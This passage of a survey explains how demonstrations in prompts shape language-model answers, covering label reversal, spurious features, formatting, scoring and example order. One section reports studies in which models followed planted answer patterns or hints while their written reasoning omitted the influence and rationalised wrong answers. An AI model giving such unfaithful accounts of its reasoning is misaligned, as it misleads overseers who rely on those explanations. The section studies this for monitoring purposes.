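The 80-point figure comes from the hate-speech set, where one label is much more common than the other. Reversing every label therefore also reverses which label is more common in the prompt. A model that favours the more frequent label would lose a lot of accuracy without using the pairing. Yoo and colleagues checked this on the unbalanced datasets by using equal numbers of each label. Sensitivity fell but still averaged 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for the larger GPT-NeoX, so frequency explains only part of the effect.

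Sensitivity also rose with the number of demonstrations and fell when the prompt described the task in more detail. I would put most weight on this last result, because it means that prompt writers can partly control how much a model relies on its demonstrations.

### Recognising a task and learning a mapping

A model can use demonstrations in two ways, and we can distinguish them by reversing the labels. Here is the film-review prompt with its labels reversed and its instruction removed, so only the demonstrations indicate the task.

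> Review: A warm and funny film. Label: negative
>
> Review: I left after an hour. Label: positive
>
> Review: The cast rescues a weak script. Label:

A model that only recognises a known task treats reviews followed by "positive" or "negative" as ordinary sentiment labelling, and classifies the last review using what it learned in training. That review is mildly favourable, so the model answers "positive". A model that learns the mapping from the examples, where praise is labelled "negative", answers "negative".

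| Labels in the demonstrations | Answer from recognition | Answer from learning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | positive |
| Random | positive | No consistent rule to learn |
| Reversed | positive | negative |
| "Foo" for negative, "bar" for positive | No basis for choosing | bar |

Correct labels can't separate the two processes, because both give the same answer. Random labels test mainly whether recognition is enough.

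The Bayesian view of demonstrations explains how one model can tolerate random labels and still follow reversed ones. Suppose a label agrees with the review 90% of the time under the ordinary task and 10% under a reversed task. Each reversed demonstration multiplies the odds of the reversed task by nine, and each correct one divides them by nine. Among sixteen random labels, about eight are correct and eight are reversed, so their effects cancel out and the prior odds still favor the ordinary task. Sixteen reversed labels all raise the odds of the reversed task. Real models shift far more slowly than this, but a small drop in accuracy from random labels is not evidence that a model ignores how reviews and labels are paired.

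### Reversed labels and model size

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues ran this test on five families of models in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), using 16 demonstrations per class. They reversed a growing share of the demonstration labels but scored answers against the true labels. If all the labels were reversed, a model that followed them perfectly would score 0%, and one that ignored them would keep its usual accuracy.

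When the example labels were flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. Smaller models changed much less and often stayed at or above 50%. Labels such as "foo" and "bar" gave a consistent result, lowering accuracy much more in small models than in large ones. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM did no better than chance with 8 or 62 billion weights but clearly better with 540 billion.

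Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override the meaning of labels emerges with scale. The PaLM comparison supports this best, because those models differ only in size. The OpenAI results are harder to interpret because the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, fell only to chance, and because OpenAI has not published the size of text-davinci-002, which was also trained differently.

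Training matters as well as size. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained to follow instructions, never fell below chance accuracy when the labels were reversed. But when the labels were "foo" and "bar", it beat PaLM by 9.6 points at 8 billion weights. Instruction training apparently made the model better at learning new mappings but increased its reliance on the labels' familiar meanings even more. This may not hold for every kind of instruction training, since text-davinci-002 also belongs to a family trained on instructions but readily followed reversed labels.

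Later work makes a sharp size threshold look doubtful. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights and concluded that they cannot learn to follow reversed labels. But the effect of reversed labels on the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B was still growing as examples were added. One reversed demonstration lowered its accuracy on sentiment tasks by only 5 to 10 points. With eight demonstrations, it scored 92.5% on film-review sentences when the labels were correct and 47.4% when they were reversed. More reversed examples might have pushed accuracy well below 50%.

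The main support for "cannot" is an override rate of exactly zero, but the rate would be zero whatever the model did. It counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed label, and no answer can match both because the reversal always changes the label.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including some with little more than a billion weights, learned reversed labels on some tasks. But the labels' familiar meanings still affect performance. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually performed significantly worse with reversed labels than with ordinary ones, even at the largest number of demonstrations tested.

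### Where wrong labels take effect inside a model

If a model both recognises the task and learns the reversed mapping, the correct and reversed answers must compete somewhere in its layers. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) looked for where this happens in *Overthinking the Truth*. They gave 11 models up to 40 demonstrations from 14 text-classification datasets. In the main condition, every label was wrong, and all inputs of one class received the same wrong label. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J increasingly chose the wrong label that the demonstrations assigned to the class, which indicates that it was following the pattern rather than just getting confused.

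The researchers then used a method called the logit lens to read a provisional answer from each layer. A transformer normally turns only the vector from its last layer into probabilities for the next token, but the logit lens applies the same output step to vectors from earlier layers. In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the demonstrations were right or wrong. After a certain layer, accuracy kept rising with correct labels but fell with wrong ones. In GPT-J, this split came between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every dataset.

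The middle layers often favoured a correct answer that later layers changed. Averaged over the datasets, GPT-J scored 65.5% with correct labels and 37.4% with wrong ones. Switching off everything after layer 16 raised the score with wrong labels to 47.7%, recovering only a little over a third of the loss. Similar interventions at fixed layers gained less than 3 points in GPT2-XL and less than 1 in GPT-NeoX, although all 11 models had some earlier layer that scored higher than the final one.

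Most of GPT-J's recovery came from attention. Switching off only the late attention heads gave 47.6%, compared with 38.0% for switching off only the late per-position steps. Halawi and colleagues therefore searched for heads that attend to the labels of earlier inputs from the same class as the query. They used a toy task in which vegetables, for example, were labeled "sport". When the query was "beet", such a head attended to the "sport" labels after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale", and made "sport" more likely as the answer.

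Setting the outputs of the five GPT-J heads with the strongest pattern, about 1% of the total, to zero reduced the accuracy gap between correct and wrong demonstrations by 38.9% on average across the 14 real datasets. It barely hurt accuracy with correct demonstrations, and removing five random heads had little effect. The five heads were chosen using a separate toy task, so the result can't be an artefact of selecting them on the test data. When only half of the labels were wrong, removing the same heads reduced the gap by only 15%.

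Halawi and colleagues called these false induction heads, but they may not be specific to false labels, since the label-retrieving circuit described earlier also copies whatever label is attached to a matching input. When the researchers replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B", the middle layers no longer beat chance on film-review sentences with wrong demonstrations. Those layers' earlier correct answers had apparently depended on what the label words mean. This may mean that recognition produces an answer first and the learned mapping then competes with it in later layers. The evidence for this order comes from models released in 2023 or earlier, none with more than 20 billion weights.

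### Correct labels that mislead

Correctly labelled demonstrations can still lower a model's accuracy. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited film-review sentences to change their sentiment, then updated the labels to match. For example, "I can say this film is wonderful", labelled positive, might become "I can't say this film is wonderful", labelled negative. With 32 edited demonstrations, accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 98.2% to 66.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 96.4% to 56.9% for Llama-2-7B.

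General confusion about the task can't explain the drop, because the prompts stated the task explicitly and replacing the demonstrations with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east" did only mild damage. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the models pick up the reversal of sentiment as part of the rule. These correct labels would look much like reversed ones to a model that matches inputs mainly by words such as "wonderful". The effect of the demonstrations depends on how the model represents the pairing of input and label, which may differ from the pairing a human reader would check.

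The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected on this task. In a test on hard logic problems, the researchers added distracting facts to the demonstrations without changing the answers. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 fell only from 87.1% to 86.6%, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9%. Newer and larger models seem better at separating the task from the peculiarities of its examples, at least when the labels are correct.

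### Noisy examples and newer models

In mathematics, demonstrations usually contain a worked solution instead of a label. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, corrupted such solutions in prompts for Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. They replaced half of the tokens with "XXX", replaced all of the words, or shuffled the words. Accuracy on two sets of school mathematics problems hardly fell in most settings. They concluded that strong models tend to ignore the examples.

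This is weaker evidence about labels than it may seem, because masking and shuffling remove information without supplying a consistent wrong answer for the model to copy. They are closer to random labels than to reversed ones. The stronger models also had little benefit to lose, since they did about as well with no examples once Cheng and colleagues had fixed a scoring script that often extracted the wrong number from an answer. Older models such as Llama-2-7B still gained from the examples.

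Examples can also change which problems a model gets right without changing its accuracy. On 1,319 grade-school problems, Llama-3.1-8B made almost the same number of errors with eight examples as with none, but about half of the errors were on different problems. It failed 91 problems in both conditions, 92 only without examples and 91 only with them. Adding examples changed whether the answer was right on 183 problems, or 14% of the set. Some of this may be because the model is sensitive to any change in the prompt, but a model unaffected by the examples would have given the same answers.

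Cheng and colleagues also offered attention plots as support. The main plots show a single head in the last layer of the 7-billion-parameter model, on one randomly chosen problem. The examples receive mostly low attention, and the instruction and question receive more. Plots that average over all heads in each layer look similar.

The colours don't show shares of attention, however. Cheng and colleagues put the weights on a logarithmic scale, so that a weight $\alpha$ has the colour value

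$$c = 1 + \frac{\max(\ln(\alpha + 10^{-7}),\, -15)}{15}$$

Suppose 1,000 example tokens each have a weight of 0.0003 and 50 question tokens each have a weight of 0.01. The examples get 30% of the attention in total and the question gets 50%. The plot's colours show a value of 0.46 for each example token and 0.69 for each question token, but not the totals, so a long set of examples can look faint even when it receives a large share of the attention.

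Even accurate totals would not test the main claim, because attention weights from late layers or averaged over heads are a poor guide to what a model relies on. Cheng and colleagues did not disable any heads or patch any states. Their plots are consistent with models that ignore the examples. The accuracy tests are better evidence, but they show only that these models could solve the problems without intact solutions to copy.

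Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering, may not notice bad examples. Two 2026 benchmarks give some evidence of this, although neither uses wrong labels as its noise. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that even random documents in the prompt can sharply lower the accuracy of strong reasoning models. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which puts noise into user messages and tool outputs, found that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related. Its analysis of the reasoning traces suggests that models often invent an explanation that makes the noise seem sensible. A consistent error in the demonstrations would be easier to justify in this way than random noise, because it looks like a deliberate rule.

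## Which features of the examples does a model copy?

Correctly labelled examples can still fit more than one rule. Suppose a prompt labels positive reviews 1 and negative reviews 0, and every positive review happens to end in an exclamation mark and every negative one in a full stop. The labels could then stand for either sentiment or punctuation.

> Review: A warm and funny film! Label: 1
>
> Review: I left after an hour. Label: 0
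>
> Review: The best cast of the year! Label: 1
>
> Review: The plot makes no sense. Label: 0
>
> Review: I want my money back! Label:

In all four examples, the label 1 could mean that the review is positive or that it contains an exclamation mark. The two rules give different answers for the last review, 0 by sentiment and 1 by punctuation. Nothing in the prompt favours sentiment, though most human readers would think of it straight away. The model's answer therefore shows which rule it was biased towards before it processed any examples.

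### When two rules fit equally well

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, built prompts like this from real datasets. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, eight per label, in which two features predicted the label equally well. The test set $D$ contained 1,200 inputs on which the two features disagreed. For each rule $h$, the researchers computed how often the model's answer $f(x)$ matched it:

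$$\text{accuracy on } h = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = h(x)]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. There are only two labels and the two rules always give different ones, so the two accuracies add up to 100%. A score near 50% is ambiguous, because the test set is balanced and a model that gave every input the same label would also get 50% on both rules.

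The experiments covered two versions of GPT-3: davinci, the base model, and text-davinci-002, which had further training to follow instructions. When sentiment and final punctuation pointed to different labels, davinci followed sentiment on 98.3% of the test reviews and text-davinci-002 on 99.1%. The models also strongly favored sentiment over review length and the presence of words in capitals.

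This preference didn't extend to every task. In one set of examples, the labels matched both whether one sentence followed from another and the source of the text, such as government documents or fiction. Davinci followed the source on 88.5% of the test pairs, while text-davinci-002 did so on 34.1%. On a set of toxic and harmless comments, neither model had a clear preference. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction training may have exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks. If so, which feature a model copies from ambiguous examples depends partly on its training.

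The researchers then tried four ways to steer the models towards the less favoured feature. They added an instruction naming the feature, replaced 1 and 0 with meaningful label words, or added a one-sentence explanation to each demonstration. Fourth, they replaced half of the demonstrations with ones that broke the tie, such as a negative review with an exclamation mark and the label 1. The table shows how often text-davinci-002 then followed the intended feature instead of sentiment.

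| Intended feature | No help | Instruction | Label words | Explanations | Tie-breaking examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant review | 7.6% | 98.9% | 99.5% | 73.6% | 99.3% |
| Short or long review | 1.4% | 18.9% | 72.3% | 57.4% | 23.9% |
| Words in capitals | 1.6% | 38.3% | 12.8% | 44.0% | 43.8% |
| Final punctuation | 0.9% | about 15% | 3.4% | 49.5% | 2.0% |

Switching the model from sentiment to the subject of the review was easy, but switching it to punctuation was very hard. The label words for punctuation were a poor hint ("other" for an exclamation mark and "period" for a full stop), but the instruction stated the rule outright, and the model still followed it in only about one answer in seven. The 49.5% for explanations may mean the model followed punctuation half the time, or that it hardly distinguished the reviews.

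The last column is hard to reconcile with a simple Bayesian account. Punctuation fits all of these demonstrations, while sentiment fits only half. If labels matched their rule 90% of the time, as in the earlier calculation for reversed labels, eight examples that fit only punctuation would multiply the odds in its favor by 43 million. Yet the model followed sentiment on 98% of the test reviews. Either each example counted for far less than the calculation assumes, or the model could hardly use punctuation to choose labels. The second explanation would fit Gao and Gao's finding that some properties never become usable keys.

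The effect of an instruction also depended on the model's training. Averaged over all the tasks, an instruction raised text-davinci-002's use of the less favoured feature by 24.2 points but lowered davinci's by 2.4 points. Label words could work even when an instruction did not. In one task, the model answered yes-or-no questions about a passage, and the competing feature was whether the question began with a word like "is" or one like "does". When instructed to use this feature, text-davinci-002 followed it on 16.5% of questions, slightly less than without the instruction. With the label words "be" and "do", it followed the feature on 99.9%.

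These models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The method still applies, and a test is still needed because both rules give the right answer on ordinary reviews. Success on those reviews can't show which rule the model is using.

### Examples of unequal length

Operators often choose examples in which two features partly match, though rarely perfectly. Complaints, for example, may run longer than compliments. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, tested an extreme case. They gave five models with 2.7 to 8 billion weights 16 demonstrations, made up of the shortest available inputs of one class and the longest of the other. They then sorted the test inputs by length into six groups and measured the accuracy for each class in each group.

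Accuracy dropped on inputs whose length didn't match the demonstrations of their class, which suggests that the model had learned more than the task. After short "true" examples and long "false" ones, a long input that should have been "true" was more likely to get the wrong label.

The effect usually appeared at around eight demonstrations and grew as more were added, up to the maximum of 32. On one dataset, the models showed a bias even when the average lengths of the two classes differed by only two or three words. Among OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion weights, the bias had no consistent relation to model size.

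This seems to conflict with the results of Si and colleagues, whose models almost ignored length when it competed with sentiment. But Si and colleagues tested which feature decides the answer when the two conflict, whereas Schoch and Ji measured whether length affects accuracy at all, which it can do even if the model mostly performs the intended task. The two datasets that Schoch and Ji feature most, one on inference and one on paraphrases, are also deliberately hard. A model that can barely tell whether two scrambled sentences mean the same thing may well rely on a feature it can detect easily. This would also explain why davinci followed sentiment on reviews but followed the source of the text on inference.

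Demonstrations could also undo a length bias. Schoch and Ji fine-tuned models on 200 examples in which length was skewed by label, which built the bias into the weights, and then added demonstrations to the prompt. Sixteen randomly chosen demonstrations, in which length and label were roughly unrelated, counteracted the bias without creating a new one. Demonstrations with the opposite skew overcorrected, and the models picked up the reversed bias.

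An operator should remove the link between a label and an irrelevant feature, not reverse it. Random selection does this only if the pool of examples is balanced. If long reviews in the pool are mostly negative, a random sample will be skewed the same way.

### Layout and separators

Min and colleagues found that a model learns partly from the form of its demonstrations, which includes their layout. Small changes in form, such as writing "REVIEW - ... LABEL - ..." instead of "Review: ... Label: ...", don't change what the prompt means, so one might expect them not to matter.

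Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, tested this on 53 classification tasks. They wrote a small grammar that generates equivalent formats by changing capital letters, spaces, separators and the numbering of options, and kept the examples and their order fixed. For a set of formats $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ with accuracies $m(p_i)$, they defined the spread as

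$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i) - \min_i m(p_i)$$

With ten random formats per task, the median spread in accuracy across the LLaMA-2 and Falcon models was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, in LLaMA-2-13B. When sorting passages into four types of stereotype, LLaMA-2-7B got 4.3% right with colons after the words "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without them. Random guessing would score 25% if the four types were equally common, so the colons probably made the model's errors systematic, perhaps by biasing it towards a label that was rarely correct.

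The spread is a range, so it can only grow as more formats are tried, and spreads from different numbers of formats aren't comparable. With 320 formats and one demonstration, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points, compared with 6.4 for GPT-3.5, although GPT-3.5's largest spread was 56 points. Sensitivity to format persisted with five demonstrations instead of one, with a larger model, and with instruction training.

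No format was good in general, and one that suited one model often didn't suit another. Small edits also didn't lead steadily to a better result. When Sclar and colleagues made two single changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, which is what random ordering would produce. A simple classifier could use LLaMA-2-7B's last internal state to identify which of ten formats a prompt used, with at least 98% accuracy. The more distinct these states were, the larger the spread in accuracy between formats tended to be, but the correlation was moderate and doesn't establish that these differences cause the errors.

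Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, varied only the character between one demonstration and the next, trying 30 symbols such as a comma, a hash sign and a line break. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, the difference between the best and worst symbol was 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. For Llama-3.1-70B it was 16 points, only two fewer than for the 8B model, despite a roughly ninefold increase in size.

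OpenAI's GPT-4o had the largest difference, 46 points, but this figure exaggerates how unstable the model was. Its accuracy averaged 69.3% over the 30 symbols but fell to 33.0% with the question mark, which alone accounts for more than half of the variance. A question mark might suggest that the previous answer is in doubt, or that another question follows, but nobody has tested these explanations.

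In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy at looking up a key in a list of entries ranged from 0 to 95% depending on the separator. Su and colleagues report that a line break raises the "attention scores" of the correct key by 25% compared with a space. They obtained these scores by feature ablation, which removes parts of the input and measures how the output changes. The result therefore shows that the answer depended more on the correct entry with a line break, but not whether any attention head gave that entry more weight.

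The most useful finding from Su and colleagues is that adding one line before the demonstrations to name the separator can raise accuracy. The line raised average accuracy over all separators on a set of common-sense questions from 29.9% to 57.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 52.2% to 77.8% for the 70-billion-weight version. Much of the lost accuracy apparently came from uncertainty about where one example ended and the next began. But the gains were much smaller in some cases, such as 1.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B on the same questions.

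### How much of the spread comes from scoring?

Measured accuracy depends on how the test scores the model's answer. One common method compares the probabilities of the answer options, such as the letters A to D, and another searches the output for a fixed pattern. A model that would write "The answer is (2)" can be marked wrong under either method when the expected answer is "B", even if both labels refer to the same option. A change of format might therefore affect only whether the scoring method detects the answer.

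Sclar and colleagues' own results are some evidence for this. Among single format changes, 24% moved accuracy by at least 5 points when the output had to begin with the expected answer, but only 11% did when the researchers compared the probabilities of the valid labels.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the reported sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and had another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90% under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. Fixed rules worked just as well for mathematics, where they could recognise equivalent expressions.

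The templates varied the wording of the instruction, the option labels and how the prompt requested an answer, but not the layout of demonstrations, so the result may not apply to the spreads that Sclar and colleagues or Su and colleagues found. The collapse in the key-lookup task, for example, might be a real failure to find the right entry. Still, Su and colleagues used a standard scoring program, and part of their spread may have the same cause as Gemma's.

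I also think the choice of template matters. To check the judge, human annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each of six datasets under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answers were right under some templates and wrong under others. On a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%. The models always chose their most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain these differences. A stable average score doesn't guarantee that a particular user gets the same answer, because changes in both directions can cancel out, as they did when Cheng and colleagues added examples to mathematics problems.

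Whether an unreadable answer is an artefact also depends on what the answer is for. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) asked four models the same questions in five output formats, without varying any demonstrations. The average difference between the best and worst format was 76 points for Phi-4, 55 for Gemma-2-9B, 22 for Mistral-7B and 2 for Qwen-2.5-72B. Most of the difference came from answers that the scoring program couldn't read. When asked for JSON, Phi-4 usually put its answer inside a code block. The program could read only 2.8% of these outputs, and accuracy was 0.7%.

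A person could have understood many of those answers, but software that requires plain JSON would have failed on them, just as the scoring program did. A limit of 24 tokens per answer may also have inflated Mehta's figures, since it would cut off many models before they finished when the requested format included some reasoning.

Mehta's 2026 study tested four models, all from 2024 or earlier. The newest models that Hua and colleagues tested, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are from early 2025. Their accuracy on the science questions had standard deviations across templates of half a point and 2 points, respectively. These results suggest that strong models from 2025 are fairly stable under ordinary rewording, but they don't measure how a different layout of the examples affects a frontier model of late 2026.

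Nearly all of this evidence concerns ability rather than safety. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats format sensitivity in safety tests as a concern that researchers should check, because they cannot infer it from general-knowledge scores. It recommends that safety studies publish their templates and try reasonable variations before treating a score as independent of format.

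### Patterns that point to the wrong answer

A regularity in the examples does little harm as long as it also holds for the query. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, produced a case in which it doesn't hold. This task, called hindsight neglect, is one of the winning entries described in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023).

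The task is to judge whether a person was right to take a bet. In one question, David has a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of winning 5, takes the bet and happens to win. The expected value is

$$0.94 \times (-50) + 0.06 \times 5 = -46.70 \text{ dollars}$$

so the decision was a bad one despite the lucky outcome. The prompt first gives ten correctly labelled examples. In all of them, people with good bets won and people with bad bets lost, so "judge by the expected value" and "judge by the outcome" fit equally well. The test questions are the ones where the two rules disagree.

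The smallest models scored about 50%, no better than guessing. Larger models, starting at around $10^{22}$ operations of training compute, scored below 50%, which means they were systematically using the outcome. McKenzie and colleagues explain that small models can't apply either rule, while larger ones can pick up the easy rule before they can apply the hard one. If this is right, the trend should reverse once a model can calculate expected values reliably. It did reverse in Google's PaLM models, and GPT-4 also did well.

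The scores show that these models judged by the outcome, but not that the examples taught them to. McKenzie and colleagues hypothesise that misleading examples are the cause, but the models could also have learned the mistake from training text, since people often praise a lucky gamble and condemn an unlucky one. A better test would add examples in which outcome and expected value disagree and check whether the models switch to judging by expected value. Si and colleagues used tie-breaking examples in a similar way.

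GPT-4's success doesn't show that it was immune to regularities in examples either. The correct rule was available to it and was also the more sensible one, so its prior and its arithmetic both favored that rule. Repetitive algebra, another winning task, is similarly ambiguous. Nine of the ten examples have the answer 39, the last has the answer 35, and the correct answer to the query is 39. GPT-4 was almost always right, but a model that copied the most common answer would have been right too. Some larger models from other families did worse than smaller ones because they copied the 35.

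### Reliance that the explanation leaves out

Since 2022, people have commonly had models write out their reasoning before answering, a practice called chain-of-thought prompting. This reasoning does not always reveal when a model is following a pattern such as the exclamation marks. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice examples so that the correct option always had the same letter. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for the new question too, but never mentioned the arrangement in their written reasoning. When that letter was wrong, they gave detailed arguments for it.

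The letter pattern could be detected only because the experiment controlled it. If moving the correct options in the examples to different letters changes the answer to an otherwise identical question, the answer relied on the pattern, regardless of the explanation. An operator who reads only the explanation would see a plausible argument about the question's content and might look for the error there instead of in the choice of examples, which caused it.

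Reasoning models also leave out influences on their answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes later experiments in which researchers inserted a suggested answer into the prompt. Models usually adopted it, even when they would otherwise have answered differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. This is indirect evidence about demonstrations, since a suggested answer is a single explicit statement while a letter pattern is spread across several examples. A model that reported every explicit hint could still fail to mention the pattern, because the prompt never states it.

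Such omissions can occur even when nothing in the prompt causes them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) asked models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some gave the same answer to both questions and justified each with a coherent argument, apparently because of a built-in bias towards "yes" or "no". The rate reached 13% in one production model but was only 0.37% in DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. These much lower rates are consistent with the figures for suggested answers, because they measure how often a model contradicts itself on ordinary questions, while those figures measure how often it admits an influence that the experimenters planted.

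*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 biased examples, unbiased examples or none, and classified the reasoning that followed. In some cases, the model reasoned correctly towards the right answer, then gave the biased one without support. The switch was more abrupt when the reasoning didn't mention the bias. A monitor could flag these cases by checking whether the conclusion follows from the steps, but this check would miss a rationalisation whose steps do lead to the wrong answer.

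Examples can also move a reasoning model towards the right feature. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) had models predict students' grades from several facts about each student, the most informative being hours spent studying. Without examples, several models, including Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1, predicted less accurately as they reasoned longer, and they gave more weight to misleading facts. With examples of students and their actual grades, the predictions followed study hours more closely at every length of reasoning, and the errors were smaller for all models tested. The evidence that models relied more on study hours is correlational, and changing only a student's study hours would measure that reliance directly.

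## How much do the order and position of examples matter?

The film-review prompt gives a positive example first and a negative one second. Swapping them doesn't change the information in the examples, but it can still change a language model's answer. In early models, the order could determine whether a prompt worked at all.

### Why order can change an answer

Most language models process each token using only that token and the ones before it, so the vectors for the second demonstration can contain information about the first, but not the reverse. Whichever demonstration comes first, the query can attend to both, but swapping them changes their keys and values.

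Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, compared four causal models from the Llama and Vicuna families, in which tokens cannot attend to later ones, with three Flan models, in which all tokens of the prompt can attend to one another. They drew ten demonstrations for each test question and tried them in 20 orders. Of the questions that a model got right by majority vote, they measured the share that it got wrong in at least one order. On film reviews with five grades of sentiment, this share was 45 to 58% for the causal models and 7 to 19% for the Flan models. On MMLU, the academic multiple-choice test, it was 18 to 25% for the causal models and 10 to 11% for the Flan models.

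They also moved one demonstration through the ten positions and compared the vectors for one of its tokens at each position. In a Flan model, the similarity between any two of these vectors was usually above 0.90, where 1 means they point in the same direction. In Llama-2-7B, it fell as low as 0.55. The vector from the first position, where no other demonstrations come before it, differed most.

One-way attention is a plausible cause, but this comparison doesn't isolate it, because the two groups of models were also trained differently. A model will also be stable if it makes little use of its demonstrations. The Flan model that was most stable on film reviews got only 36% of them right by majority vote, compared with 48 to 50% for the ordinary models.

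*Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) provides causal evidence for a related effect in multiple-choice questions about a passage. The passage can come before or after the question and its options. When it comes last, the options' vectors can't contain anything from it. The researchers traced the order effect to this one-way attention by disabling attention between the options and the passage, and by patching in option vectors that did contain the passage's information. The same logic should apply to demonstrations, although the experiment reordered larger blocks of the prompt.

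### Recency and majority-label bias

Early evidence comes from *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), which gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 different sets of four labelled film reviews, each in every possible order. Accuracy ranged from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%, depending on the set and the order. Changing the order could affect accuracy as much as changing the examples.

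"Calibrate Before Use" (Zhao et al., 2021) traced much of GPT-3's sensitivity to the choice and order of demonstrations to two biases. Majority-label bias is a tendency to give the most common answer in the demonstrations. Recency bias is a tendency to give answers that appear near the end. When three positive examples preceded one negative example, the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although half of them were positive, so recency had outweighed the majority. The biases also affected questions without a fixed set of labels. On a test of factual recall with four demonstrations, half of the model's answers repeated one of the four example answers, when only a quarter should have.

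Such a bias shifts the model's probabilities in the same direction for every query. Zhao and colleagues estimated the shift by replacing the query with an empty one, such as "N/A". With one prompt, the model called this 61.8% positive. Their correction, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty query:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{p(y \mid \text{prompt}, x)}{p(y \mid \text{prompt}, \text{"N/A"})}$$

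Suppose the model assigns a review a 58% probability of being positive and a 42% probability of being negative. The scores are 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10, so the corrected answer is "negative". This correction takes almost no extra computation and raised average accuracy by up to 30 points.

Recency can't be the whole explanation, however. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four examples in GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion weights. Here too, the best orders came close to the results of models trained on the full dataset, and the worst came close to guessing. The ranking of label patterns, such as negative-positive-positive-negative, looked random from one model to the next, though the same patterns should work well in every model if the last label were decisive. One order gave 88.7%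 accuracy in the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% in the next smaller one.

Lu and colleagues found that most failing prompts made the model give one label far too often, as Zhao and colleagues' account predicts. Calibration also raised accuracy in their tests, but accuracy still varied widely between orders. Some of the order effect must therefore depend on particular combinations of examples, and one correction per label can't remove that part. Later models also have parts that counteract recency, such as the brake heads that lower the probability of the latest label.

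### Order compared with the choice of examples

People who write prompts usually put more effort into choosing examples than into ordering them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested whether that is justified. A new set of examples normally comes in a new random order, so simply comparing sets mixes the effect of the examples with the effect of their order. To separate the two, they gave each set a default order. For classification tasks, they sorted the labels alphabetically, then the examples within each label. For other tasks, they sorted all the examples alphabetically. They then defined an "order" as a fixed rearrangement of the default, so they could apply the same order to any set.

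For each model and task, they combined ten sets of examples with ten orders and measured accuracy on 500 test questions. This gives a grid of 100 accuracies $a_{ij}$, for set $i$ in order $j$. Order sensitivity is the standard deviation across the orders of one set, averaged over the sets. Selection sensitivity is the standard deviation across the sets in one order, averaged over the orders:

$$S_{\text{order}} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \text{std}_j(a_{ij}), \qquad S_{\text{selection}} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \text{std}_i(a_{ij})$$

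Fourteen of the 15 models were open models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights, and the other was GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI. The tasks included sorting news articles and encyclopedia entries by topic, academic multiple-choice questions, and mathematics problems. Prompts had 8 to 28 demonstrations.

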